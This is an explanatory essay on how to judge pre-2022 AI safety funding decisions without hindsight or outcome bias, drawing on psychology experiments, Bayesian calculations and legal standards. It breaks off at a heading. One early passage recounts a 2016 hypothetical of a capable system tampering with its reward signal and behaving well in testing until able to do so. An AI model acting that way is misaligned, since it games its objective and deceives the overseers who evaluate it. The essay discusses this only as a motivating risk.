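# Judging pre-2022 AI safety portfolios without hindsight bias

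## What was funded before 2022, and why the verdicts are disputed

AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. Between 2015 and 2021, the part of the field concerned with far more capable future systems was small, and a few philanthropic funders paid for much of it. Most people in it thought such systems were probably decades away. AI then improved much faster than most forecasters had expected, and people began to argue about whether the funders had supported the right work.

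### Who paid, and for what

The first large round of grants came in 2015, when the Future of Life Institute chose 37 research teams from nearly 300 applicants (*$11M AI safety research program launched*). Most of the money came from Elon Musk and the rest from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures had created. Open Philanthropy started its own AI programme that year and later became the field's largest funder. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

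Smaller funders joined later. The Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017 and made modest grants, often to individuals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, funded mainly by Skype founder Jaan Tallinn, followed in 2019, and a few cryptocurrency holders made large one-off donations in 2021. Early budgets were tiny by later standards. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the budgets of the two best-known institutes at about $1 million a year each, while the *AI safety funder bulletin* lists about $400 million from Coefficient Giving for 2025 alone.

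A funder's or field's *portfolio* is all the projects it pays for in a period, considered together. The pre-2022 AI safety portfolio included several quite different kinds of work.

Some of the money went to theoretical research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where researchers used mathematics and formal logic to work out how an ideally rational machine should reason and choose. Open Philanthropy first gave to MIRI in 2016 despite strong reservations about its research agenda. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) explains that the funder soon gave more because a well-regarded outside researcher had praised MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The funder remained sceptical, but justified the grant by a small chance that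 the research would prove extremely valuable.

Other grants paid for academic centres where professors and students could treat safety as an ordinary research subject. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) describes the launch of one such centre under Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook. The centre's topics included how a machine might infer people's values from their behaviour. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017) records another grant, to an Oxford institute under the philosopher Nick Bostrom that studied long-run risks to humanity.

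A third kind of work dealt with learning systems, programs that improve at a task from data or by trial and error. Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, gave an example of the problem these researchers were worried about in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, his 2016 case for entering the field. A program that learns to play Atari games tries to maximise its score. A far more capable program, able to act freely in the real world, could get a higher score by tampering with the signal that reports it, and might behave well in testing until it became able to do so. In the 2015 round, one team planned to build algorithms that detect situations they weren't designed for and ask a human for help. Another planned to test methods for learning people's preferences from choices that are often impulsive or inconsistent.

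Funders also supported fellowships, workshops and courses meant to increase the number of technically trained people who understood the problem. Karnofsky argued that this field-building could prove useful even if the research the larger field produced along the way did not.

The grant least like the others was $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory that worked mainly on advancing AI itself. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI, which gave Karnofsky a seat on its board, and much less to come from the research the grant would fund.

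The spread of Open Philanthropy's funding was partly deliberate. In the funder's own 2025 account, *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Alexander Berger and Oehlsen recall that few interventions looked obviously good in the early years. Open Philanthropy therefore backed people who disagreed with one another about the risks and the remedies.

### The surge

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that gave the general public access to a capable language model. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on such models. According to Berger and Oehlsen, spending on AI data centres passed $200 billion in 2024, nearly ten times the figure for 2015. They also note that in February 2025 both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic said their models were getting close to being able to help someone design a biological weapon.

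By late 2026, AI agents often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. They have not yet caused a change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

### What the two sides hold

Much of the dispute is about timelines. In this literature, a *timeline* is a probability distribution over when some milestone arrives. For example, a builder might give a 10% chance of finishing a kitchen by June, 50% by August and 90% by Christmas. The *median* of that timeline is August, the 50% date. The milestone is usually *transformative AI*, Open Philanthropy's 2016 term for AI that brings a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.

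Critics say that the funders' AI timelines were too long, that an attentive person could have seen this at the time, and that the long timelines influenced which work got funded. The best-known version of this criticism is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), which set off a long exchange with Karnofsky and others. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, one of the grantees. His main example is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, which estimated how much computation transformative AI would need based on the human brain and other biological quantities, and arrived at a median date about thirty years away. Yudkowsky thinks that method is absurd on its face and should have looked absurd in 2020.

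Defenders answer that a funder can prepare for transformative AI to arrive early without expecting it to. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, and wrote that without that chance he would have given the cause a lower priority. The argument depends on *leverage*, which is how much a dollar or a year of work changes the result in a given scenario. A kitchen fire extinguisher, for example, has high leverage in a pan fire and almost none in a gas explosion.

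Leverage can justify planning for early arrival first, even if a funder thinks it unlikely. Suppose early arrival has a probability of 10%, and a dollar does ten times as much good in that case as in the other. The early scenario then contributes 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 to the dollar's expected value, and the late one contributes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If the multiplier is three instead of ten, the early scenario contributes only 0.3, and the late one should come first. These multipliers are invented, and the real ones are a matter of judgment, which is one reason the dispute has lasted.

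In 2015, the Future of Life Institute was already funding a project by Owen Cotton-Barratt to model the balance between *short-horizon work*, which should pay off within about ten years, and *long-horizon work*, which needs longer. Cotton-Barratt expected superintelligent systems to be many years away, and he saw this as a reason to build up long-term research capacity. But he also pointed out that work on distant problems can wait and more people will be available to do it later, while work on near problems has to be done now if it is to be done at all.

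The two positions are less opposed than they sound, because one forecast can include both a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of 2050. Critics and defenders disagree about which part of that forecast determined where the money went, and the funder's published reasons differ between grants. Open Philanthropy justified the OpenAI grant partly by saying that the cause would matter disproportionately if transformative AI came sooner than expected, and that OpenAI would then be an extraordinarily important organisation. In explaining its grants to the Berkeley centre and MIRI, it cited the growth of the field and the quality of the research, and said little about timelines. The claim that short timelines shaped the portfolio is therefore well supported for one very large grant, but for the others it needs more evidence than the grant pages provide.

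### Why the result does not settle it

A decision can be judged *ex ante*, from what the decider knew at the time, or *ex post*, using knowledge of what followed. A year of home insurance is a sensible purchase ex ante, even if the house does not burn down and the money is wasted ex post. Calling the pre-2022 portfolio a mistake because AI arrived fast and the portfolio contained a lot of slow work confuses these two ways of judging.

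*Outcome bias* is the habit of rating a decision better or worse because of how it turned out, even though the decision-maker had the same information either way. For example, we condemn a drunk driver who hits somebody but excuse one who gets home safely. If a funder estimated a 10% chance that AI would arrive early, and it did, the estimate may have been poor or an unlikely event may have happened. We can't tell which from a single outcome.

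If AI research had stalled after 2021, critics would probably have complained that nervous philanthropists had wasted money on science fiction by making the same grants. Karnofsky foresaw a version of this complaint in 2016, when one of his reservations was that catastrophic accidents might turn out to be easy to prevent, making early work look in hindsight like a poor use of resources.

The outcome is also not yet fully known. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander concludes that Cotra's date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, although many of the report's other assumptions held up well. Matthew Barnett, replying to Yudkowsky, pointed out that Cotra had set a very high bar, roughly a tenfold acceleration of world economic growth, and that a median around 2050 for reaching it was still reasonable. Barnett's defence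 works only under Cotra's definition, which much of the public argument does not use.

### Why "nobody could have known" does not settle it

Critics are usually warned about *hindsight bias*, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once one knows it happened. An example from this debate is *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023), in which the original poster asked why people who had worried about AI for twenty years had prepared no campaign to persuade the public, when the need for one now seemed obvious. A commenter objected that the world had taken one of many possible paths, and that the field might just as easily have prepared for the wrong one. The poster accepted the point and added a note about hindsight to the top of the question.

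But another commenter in the same discussion, from the Center for AI Safety, said they had expected a surge in public interest before ChatGPT appeared, and had cut back on technical research during 2022 to write for a wider audience. That was too late to count against decisions made by 2021, but it does show that not everyone was surprised, even though most people were.

Forecasts made during the period are better evidence. In a reply to Yudkowsky, Toby Ord reported that in 2017 colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute each drew a curve of their own timeline without seeing the others'. The eight medians ran from 2024 to 2079, and the middle of them was 2034. So a date seventeen years ahead was a respectable opinion at an institute that Open Philanthropy was funding. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, recalled in the same exchange that a couple of leading safety researchers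 argued in 2017 for timelines of only five years. He thought they were right about the general direction but much too aggressive about the number.

This rules out the blanket excuse, but it doesn't prove that the shorter dates were better reasoned in 2017. The group that gave 2034 also gave 2054 and 2079, and a funder who believed the boldest forecasts would have expected the decisive moment by 2022. GiveWell wrote in 2015 that confident forecasts of advanced AI were difficult or impossible, while noting surveys in which many researchers gave a substantial probability to human-level systems within ten to forty years. A funder who knew this could not have known the date, but it could have prepared for the whole range. A fair critic would ask whether it did, which a reviewer can check, rather than whether it predicted the date.

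### The order of a fair review

The reviewer has to do the checks in a certain order, because each step is easy to bias once they have a verdict in mind. They first define a good decision and set the *decision date*, the day the funder made the allocation. Evidence that emerged after that date does not count for or against the decision.

Next, the reviewer establishes what the funders believed and what they funded, using documents from the time where possible, because people's memories of their own forecasts drift towards what happened. Some of these documents are unusually helpful. For example, Open Philanthropy's page on the Berkeley centre included a numerical forecast of how the centre would be doing two years later.

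Once the reviewer has the record, they can establish what a careful person could have foreseen by the decision date. The next steps are to test the funder's reasoning against that standard, and then the spending against the reasoning. Lessons come last, because a reviewer who starts with them will tend to recommend whatever would have worked best given what actually happened, and the next portfolio will face different events.

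## How knowing the outcome changes a verdict, and how much it should

Anyone who reviews the pre-2022 portfolio today knows that AI advanced quickly afterward. That knowledge can introduce hindsight bias and outcome bias, both of which psychologists have measured in experiments. The evidence for outcome bias is cleaner, and some of what looks like hindsight bias may be sound reasoning.

### Fischhoff's experiments

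*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975, reprinted in 2003) was the founding study of hindsight bias. Fischhoff gave students in Israel a 150-word description of an unfamiliar event and four ways it might have ended. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, who had only about 12,000 men but were fighting in their own mountains. A "Before" group read the passage without being told how the event ended. Four "After" groups read the same passage with a final sentence that presented one of the four endings as true, so most of these students were told a false ending. All the students then estimated how probable each ending had been, given the passage.

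In one run, students who weren't told the ending put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while students who had read that the British won put it at 57.2%. False reports also raised the estimates. Students who had read that the Gurkhas won gave that outcome 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among students who weren't told the ending. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons over six runs with four different events, and in all of them students gave the reported ending a higher probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Very few students put it at 100%, so a reviewer can have the bias and still sincerely describe the AI surge of 2022 to 2025 as uncertain.

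The ending also changed which facts seemed relevant. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who were given no ending rated this fact 4.28, those who read that the British won rated it 5.78, and those who read that the Gurkhas won rated it 4.11. A reviewer deciding which AI results from 2020 were warnings and which were noise faces the same difficulty.

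Fischhoff then tested whether people could set the ending aside when told to. He asked 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing it, and their answers still shifted by an average of 9.2 points. He asked another 94 to guess how students elsewhere who didn't know the ending had answered, which is close to a reviewer's job, and their shift was 8.7 points. Neither figure was significantly smaller than the original 10.8.

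### Mixed replications

Later researchers usually report the size of such effects as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the outcome. They found hindsight bias among 890 participants, with an average effect size of d = 0.60. They also repeated a related 1977 study, *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, with 608 participants and found the bias again, with d = 0.40.

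Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran the same Fischhoff experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no reliable difference between the groups. An exploratory analysis pooling all their comparisons gave a d of 0.12. (The printed confidence interval, 0.07 to 0.37, is oddly off-centre for that estimate and may contain a misprint.) The replication atlas on the FORRT website lists two failed replications and one successful one in its entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. But the other failed replication, by Pinto in 2024, reports its result in almost the same words as the Brazilian study, and the two probably describe the same data.

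It isn't clear why one experiment produced a medium effect in one sample and almost nothing in another. Fischhoff's review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that researchers have found the bias in many experimental and real-world settings, and that warning people about it has no discernible effect. *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?* (Blank, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026), which Rubin describes in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, is more sceptical. The team surveyed 351 researchers presenting posters at conferences, some of whom had preregistered their work by writing down their questions and planned analysis before seeing the data. Preregistration was unrelated to how expected the results seemed afterwards, and the team concluded that the generality of hindsight bias "has been overestimated". Their result could also mean that the bias was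 present and preregistration did nothing to reduce it.

A reviewer should therefore expect knowing about the surge to raise their estimates somewhat, but there is no standard correction. Subtracting 10.8 points from every estimate would mean assuming that an average from short passages about obscure events applies in every case.

### What people get wrong when they look back

*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), a review of the field, divides the bias into three levels, which can occur separately or together. The AI examples here are invented.

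- *Memory distortion* is misremembering one's own earlier judgment. A researcher whose median date for human-level AI was 2050 in a 2018 survey might now recall having said 2035.
- *Inevitability* is the belief that the event had to happen. A commentator might say that once laboratories had begun training ever larger language models, something like ChatGPT was bound to appear by 2022.
- *Foreseeability* is the belief that one could have predicted the event oneself. An investor who made no forecast in 2020 might say, "I could see this coming."

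Only memory distortion can be settled by checking records. Fischhoff describes a study in which, just before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, people estimated how likely various events were during the trips. Months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the events they believed had occurred. To judge a claim that an outcome was inevitable, a reviewer has to ask what else might have happened, which can't be looked up directly in any archive.

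People's interests also affect what they claim to have foreseen. According to Roese and Vohs, people who had some control over a failure tend to say nobody could have seen it coming, because this protects them from blame, while bystanders tend to say they knew it all along. Israeli supporters of Benjamin Netanyahu, for instance, showed more hindsight bias after his 1999 election defeat than his victorious opponents did. If the pattern holds for AI safety, funders will understate how foreseeable the surge was and outside critics will overstate it, so neither group's recollections are a neutral starting point.

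Roese and Vohs report that a surprising outcome increases hindsight bias only if people find a coherent explanation for it afterwards. The surge has one: developers trained larger models on more data with more computing power, and the models became more capable. That explanation may be correct and still make the surge feel more predictable than it was, because it leaves out the reasons people had in 2020 for expecting progress to slow.

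### When the odds are known and the verdict still moves

Even when a reviewer gets the probabilities exactly right, the result can still affect their opinion of the decision. To isolate this effect, Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students 15 medical decisions with the odds stated. In one, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have a bypass operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His physician decided to operate, and the students rated the thinking behind that decision from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched pairs of cases, ratings averaged 0.70 higher when the result was good.

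Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students in their study whether outcomes should count in judging a decision. Seven said no, though all seven had rated successful decisions more highly. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had also rated successful decisions more highly.

Another of their experiments is closer to grant-making because it included the results of options that nobody took. A man chose between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from 30 to −30, participants rated the safe choice 15.1 when told that the gamble would have lost, and 9.3 when told that it would have won. Critics of a portfolio risk the same error when they compare a funder's grants with a rejected project that later proved valuable.

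Twenty students is a very small sample, and each of them saw both versions of a case, which let some repeat their earlier answer. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, fixed both problems by recruiting 692 people online and giving each one version of the bypass case. The outcome had a large effect on ratings. When a physician had made the decision, the average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death (d = 1.10). When the patient had made it, d was 0.77.

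Most of these participants, unlike the students in 1988, thought outcomes should count, so part of the effect reflects an openly held opinion about how to judge decisions. For a review that has adopted an ex ante standard, the most relevant result is probably the effect of 0.64 among the 44 people who said outcomes should not count. With so few people, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.1. The replication used only one scenario. It also had no group that rated the decision without learning the result, so we can't tell whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them.

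### The case for revising upward

Baron and Hershey acknowledged that outcomes are sometimes fair evidence about the quality of a decision. If a judge doesn't know everything the decision-maker knew, a bad result may be a sign that the decision-maker had reason to expect it. To rule out this inference in their experiments, they gave participants all the relevant information. In the experiment with gambles, they also told them that a fair roulette wheel decided each gamble.

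In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that a reasonable person who learns that an outcome occurred will often become more confident that the earlier evidence supported it. Both of his reasons assume that evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it.

A reviewer seldom has all the evidence a funder had in 2020, such as private conversations or unpublished results. If AI then advanced quickly, the missing evidence probably pointed toward rapid progress a little more than the reviewer would otherwise have supposed.

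The other reason applies even to a reviewer with the complete file, because people can be unsure what a body of evidence supports. Hedden imagines someone analysing data on a chemical and a rare cancer who has forgotten how to write one step of the formula. One version of the step gives an exposed person a 0.999 probability of cancer, and the other gives 0.001. The analyst has no idea which is right and so starts at about 0.5. On learning that an exposed person did get the cancer, the analyst should become more confident that 0.999 was the correct reading of the original data all along.

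Hedden uses "hindsight bias" for any upward revision of this kind. If the term covers only overestimates, his conclusion becomes that some upward revisions are not hindsight bias. He also accepts that people can revise by more than the outcome warrants, or because it flatters them.

Gerken (2024), in *Assessing the Evidence for Outcome Bias and Hindsight Bias*, replies that psychologists often recognise both of these ideas and design their studies around them, and that ample evidence for the two biases remains. Earlier studies support at least the first claim. Baron and Hershey used a roulette wheel with stated odds, so the outcome added no information about them. Fischhoff conceded in 1975 that a judge who had seen the Gurkhas win two of four similar wars could properly raise the probability of a Gurkha victory above 50% after hearing of another. But a short passage about an obscure war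 doesn't state the odds, so Hedden's argument is stronger against the hindsight experiments than against those on outcome bias.

A related argument applies to people's estimates of their own past confidence. Most of us can't say exactly how likely we thought an event was. If you believe your judgment is better than chance, learning that the event happened is some evidence that you gave it a higher probability, so you should raise your estimate of how confident you were. Mathematically, this holds whenever your earlier probability, which you are unsure of, is positively correlated with whether the event occurs.

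The natural objection is that a stated forecast is a fixed fact, so someone asked what they predicted should copy out the number. If they recalculate it using later events, they will nearly always give themselves too much credit. A defender of the argument can reply that the stated number was only a rough report of an opinion the person could not measure exactly.

The objection seems decisive for any recorded forecast. Later events don't change Karnofsky's 2016 estimate for transformative AI, for example. The argument still has some force for a funder who never wrote down a number. Hedden's version concerns the separate question of what the evidence supported.

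### How large the revision should be

Reviewers can use probability theory to calculate how large a revision is justified, provided they can say how unsure they were. Suppose a reviewer has studied the evidence available in 2020 and is undecided between two readings of it, one supporting a 10% chance of the surge and the other a 40% chance. The reviewer gives each reading a credence, or degree of belief, of 50%, so the average chance of the surge is 25%.

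Then the surge happens. To update, the reviewer multiplies the credence in each reading by the probability that reading gave to the surge:

- 40% reading: 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20
- 10% reading: 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05

The total is 0.25, and the 40% reading accounts for 0.20 of it, so its credence should now be 0.20 / 0.25 = 80%. The new average is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34%. Learning that the surge happened therefore justifies moving from 25% to 34%.

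Both readings put the chance at 40% or lower, so any weighted average of them must too. A reviewer who jumps to 80% or 90% has in effect adopted a third reading that they did not hold before.

If AI had stalled instead, the same method would have lowered the average from 25% to 22%. The fall is smaller than the rise because a stall was expected and so carries less information. Reviewers should revise upward after the surge only if they would have revised downward after a stall.

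The justified rise equals the variance of the reviewer's credences, a measure of how far apart the readings lie, divided by the original average. Here both readings are 0.15 from the average, so the variance is 0.15² = 0.0225, and the rise is 0.0225 / 0.25 = 0.09, or nine points. A reviewer who was certain that the evidence supported exactly 25% should keep that estimate.

Fischhoff's students considered four possible endings, so the average probability before any report of the outcome was 25%. Under this formula, a student torn between readings of about 9% and 41% would be justified in raising the estimate by 10.8 points, which is the average shift he found. The size of the shift therefore doesn't prove by itself that his students reasoned badly. Hedden is right to the extent that it is better evidence that outcomes change people's estimates than that they change them too much. The Nixon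 study is stronger evidence of error, because the participants' earlier answers were on record and they misremembered them.

The example also shows that critics and defenders need to argue about how likely the surge was on each side's reading. Wittlin's legal essay *Hindsight Evidence* proposes that courts weigh an outcome by how much more likely one side's account of the facts made it than the other's. With readings of 10% and 40%, the surge is four times as likely on one as on the other. If the readings were 30% and 40%, the surge would hardly help to decide between them, and a reviewer who had thought them equally plausible would raise their estimate only from 35% to 35.7%.

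The weak point is the list of readings, since a reviewer can always add one after learning the outcome. Suppose they did give 5% credence in 2020 to a reading on which the evidence supported a 90% chance of the surge, and split the rest evenly between 10% and 40%. Learning that the surge happened would then raise their average from 28% to 43%, which is a big revision but still leaves the surge less likely than not. To reach 80% or more, the reviewer must have taken the 90% reading seriously at the time, and people don't reliably remember how seriously they took an idea.

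### Why many surprises may count as one

A critic might answer that the surge consisted of dozens of surprises, which surely justify a bigger revision than one would. AI systems passed one benchmark (a standard test of some ability) after another, years before forecasters expected.

Suppose ten benchmarks were beaten early, and the three readings gave each early result a probability of 10%, 40% or 90%. If the results were independent, the probability of all ten would be about 0.35 on the 90% reading (0.9^10) and about 0.0001 on the 40% reading. The reviewer's credence in the 90% reading would rise from 5% to more than 99%, and near-certainty about the surge would look like the result of a calculation rather than a bias.

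But suppose all ten benchmarks fell because of one cause, such as the steady improvement of language models as developers made them larger. All ten then fall early if the improvement continues, and none do if it stops. The probability of ten early falls is therefore the probability that the improvement continues, which is 10%, 40% or 90% depending on the reading. The average rises to 43%, as it did for one event.

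Baron and Hershey use a deck of cards to explain how outcomes can teach us about probabilities. Someone who doesn't know what share of the deck is red can learn about it by drawing cards. But ten benchmarks with one cause provide an amount of evidence closer to one draw than to ten.

Real cases fall between these extremes. If every pair of n results has a correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they always move together, the results carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten benchmarks are worth about 1.8 independent results, and a hundred are worth only about 2. The true correlation for AI benchmarks is hard to estimate, but developers usually run each new model on many tests at once, and a better model tends to do better on most of them.

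The same discount applies when defenders argue, as they often do, that nearly every forecaster missed the surge. If twenty forecasters had read the same surveys, or had all assumed that spending on computing power could not keep growing so fast, they may all have made the same mistake. Their wrong forecasts would then not be twenty separate signs that nobody could have done better.

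## Setting the date, the standard and the reviewers

Before looking at any results, a reviewer has to decide what to judge, as of which date, how much the funder should have known, and who will judge. Writing these choices down probably won't remove hindsight bias, but it makes it harder to switch to a harsher or kinder standard after seeing the results.

### What to judge

A single grant is the easiest unit to document, because it has a date, a purpose and often a published explanation. But judging grants one at a time encourages outcome bias. If a funder makes ten independent grants, each with a 10% chance of a very valuable result, the most likely outcome is one success, and there is a 35% chance of none (0.9^10). With one success, a reviewer who judged each grant separately would find nine apparent mistakes in what may have been a sound plan.

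A research agenda, such as MIRI's theoretical work, is the natural unit for judging whether a line of research deserved support, but nobody made a single decision to fund the whole agenda. Different donors paid for MIRI's work in different years and for different reasons.

A reviewer can see from the portfolio how the funder balanced short-horizon and long-horizon work, and whether too many projects relied on the same assumption about timelines. But a portfolio includes only what the funder paid for. If a funder's biggest mistake in 2017 was spending too little on AI safety, the reviewer has to judge the funder as a whole, including the proposals it declined and the money it saved or gave to other causes.

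Judging the whole field reveals gaps that no funder filled, though nobody was in charge of the field, so nobody is clearly to blame. It also explains some portfolios that look odd on their own. Suppose other donors had already put $8 million into short-horizon work and nothing into long-horizon work. A funder who then gave $2 million entirely to long-horizon work would look reckless if judged alone, but would have left the field with an 80/20 split.

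For most reviews the portfolio is the best unit, provided the reviewer also lists what other funders were supporting at the time.

### Which date

Funders had very different evidence in 2016, mid-2020 and late 2021. In 2016 a program had just beaten a leading human player at Go, and the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was still a year away. In January 2020 OpenAI researchers published the first well-known scaling-law paper, on how language models improve with size, data and computing power. In late May they described GPT-3, a language model much larger than its predecessors. By late 2021 outsiders had had a year and a half to study GPT-3, and a descendant of it was writing short computer programs.

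Criticizing a 2016 grant for ignoring scaling laws relies on evidence that didn't exist yet, but the same criticism of a December 2021 grant is fair. A single review of all six years would hide whether a funder learned from a bad start or stopped paying attention after a good one.

Grants from mid-2020 are awkward to assess because a funder who approved one that June had probably done most of the investigating before GPT-3 appeared. It seems reasonable to judge that approval leniently and to ask whether the funder had taken GPT-3 into account by the next renewal.

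The draft of Cotra's biological-anchors report became public in September 2020, so critics can expect its forecast to account for the evidence from GPT-3. But the report can't have caused grants made in 2016 or 2017.

### How much the funder should have known

One option is to judge the spending against *what this funder believed*. Reviewers can often establish that from documents, and nobody gets blamed for lacking information. In Open Philanthropy's case, the reviewer would ask whether the spending made sense given Karnofsky's 10% estimate. But this standard excuses ignorance, because a funder who read nothing, saw no risk and spent nothing would pass.

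The standard at the other extreme is *what the best-informed person knew*. It is useful for finding out what was knowable, but it is too harsh as a test of conduct, and reviewers tend to pick the person with hindsight. The eight medians that Ord reported from 2017 were so spread out that, for a wide range of outcomes, one of them would have turned out roughly right, and we would now be tempted to call the colleague who gave it the best informed. A reviewer using this standard has to identify the person from evidence available at the time, such as a forecasting record or access to unpublished results.

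The middle standard is *what a competent funder would have found out with reasonable effort*. Negligence law takes a similar approach. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) explains that American courts ask what the defendant should have known when acting, and often use a formula from Judge Learned Hand. Under this formula, a defendant should have taken a precaution if it cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm.

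The same formula can help decide how much investigation was reasonable. Suppose a funder with $10 million to allocate could have bought independent forecasts for $50,000, and there was a 5% chance that they would have led to an allocation worth $2 million more. The expected gain was 0.05 × $2 million = $100,000, so a competent funder would have bought them. At a 1% chance, the expected gain was only $20,000, so skipping them was sensible. In a real review, someone has to estimate the probability after the event, so hindsight bias can affect the estimate.

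The competent-funder standard is the best default, adjusted for any special access to information. For example, Open Philanthropy may have learned about GPT-3 earlier than other funders because Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board. But directors have duties of confidentiality, and a reviewer would need to find out what Karnofsky knew and was free to use.

Asking separately what the funder believed is still worthwhile, because it distinguishes a funder who misread the evidence from one who read it well and then spent the money on something else.

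### Two legal models

American law has two well-developed ways of judging conduct instead of performance. One is the *business judgment rule*, under which courts presume that company directors made an acceptable decision if they were reasonably informed, acted in good faith and had no conflict of interest, even if the company lost money. Courts can also fault a careless decision that turned out well. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting with almost no paperwork, even though the sale price was well above the market price.

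The *prudent investor rule* applies to trustees, who invest money for other people. Under the Uniform Prudent Investor Act of 1994, which most American states have adopted, courts must judge trustees on the facts at the time "and not by hindsight". Courts must also consider each investment as part of the whole portfolio, so a risky holding may be fine as a small part of a balanced fund. Trustees must make a reasonable effort to check relevant facts, and must use any special expertise they have.

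A reviewer can borrow the questions about process from both rules, but has less reason to defer to a foundation than courts have to defer to directors. Courts defer partly because shareholders can sell their shares or vote the board out. The people a foundation hopes to help can do neither, so if reviewers deferred as much, hardly anyone would hold the foundation to account. A review also awards no damages, so a reviewer can reasonably expect more than the absence of gross negligence.

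Trustees diversify investments because a large loss would badly hurt the beneficiary. But a philanthropist who supplies a small part of a field's money and wants to do the most good on average may be right to concentrate on long shots.

Courts can compare a trustee with thousands of others, but very few large funders worked on AI safety in 2016, and this difference is the hardest to get around. The "competent funder" is therefore partly imaginary, and reviewers can easily give it exactly the insight that later proved important. One safeguard is to look at how carefully the funder under review investigated its other causes in those years.

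### Whether reviewers can set the outcome aside

Kamin and Rachlinski tested whether people could judge a past precaution as they would have judged it beforehand. They played 76 Stanford students a recording about a city that had built a drawbridge. Employing an operator through the winter would cost $100,000 a year and could prevent a flood that would cost $1 million, so it was worthwhile only if the yearly chance of such a flood was above 10%.

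Some students heard the evidence as members of a planning committee, and 6 of 25 (24%) wanted to hire the operator. Others acted as jurors and heard almost the same evidence, but in their case the city had gone without an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. Of these jurors, 15 of 26 (58%) held the city liable, although they were told to use only the information available when the city made its decision.

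The judge reminded a third group that hindsight is 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways events could have gone differently. These instructions made almost no difference, with 14 of 25 (56%) holding the city liable. With groups this small, the margin of error is roughly 27 percentage points either way, so the instructions may have had some benefit that the experiment didn't detect.

Students who found against the city put the yearly chance of a flood at 18% on average, and those acting as committee members who wanted the operator put it at 16%. Students who took the opposite view gave about 7% in both settings. Some may have reached a verdict first and then chosen a number above or below 10% to match it. Reviewers should therefore record their probability estimates before anyone tells them what probability would have made a grant a mistake.

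*Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (Kneer and Skoczeń, 2023) reports ten preregistered experiments with much larger samples, totaling 2,043 participants. Harmful outcomes made people think the harm had been more probable, and they judged the person responsible more harshly as a result. If outcomes affect blame this way, the probability estimate is a good place to intervene.

Warnings also failed in an earlier experiment. In *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information*, Fischhoff (1976) gave 109 volunteers general-knowledge questions with the correct answers circled, and asked how they would have responded without seeing the answers. He urged one group to work as hard as possible. He told another about the bias, showed them an example and advised them to think of reasons for the wrong answer. Both groups overestimated what they would have known by about as much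 as people who got no help.

At least one study is an exception. Weber, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*, asked 52 first-year psychology students to rate a released prisoner's risk of reoffending from 0 to 100. The average was 57 among students who knew nothing about what happened next, 78 among those who read that he had committed another violent offence, and 64 among those who read this but were told to disregard it because no assessor could have known it. That is a substantial improvement, but each group had fewer than 20 people and rated only one case, so a panel shouldn't rely on this result.

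The 49 forensic professionals in the same study showed no significant bias. Their ratings still rose from 45 to 50, and the sample was too small to show that they were immune. Roese and Vohs describe the wider evidence on expertise as mixed, so appointing AI experts to the panel isn't a remedy in itself.

### Writing down the alternatives

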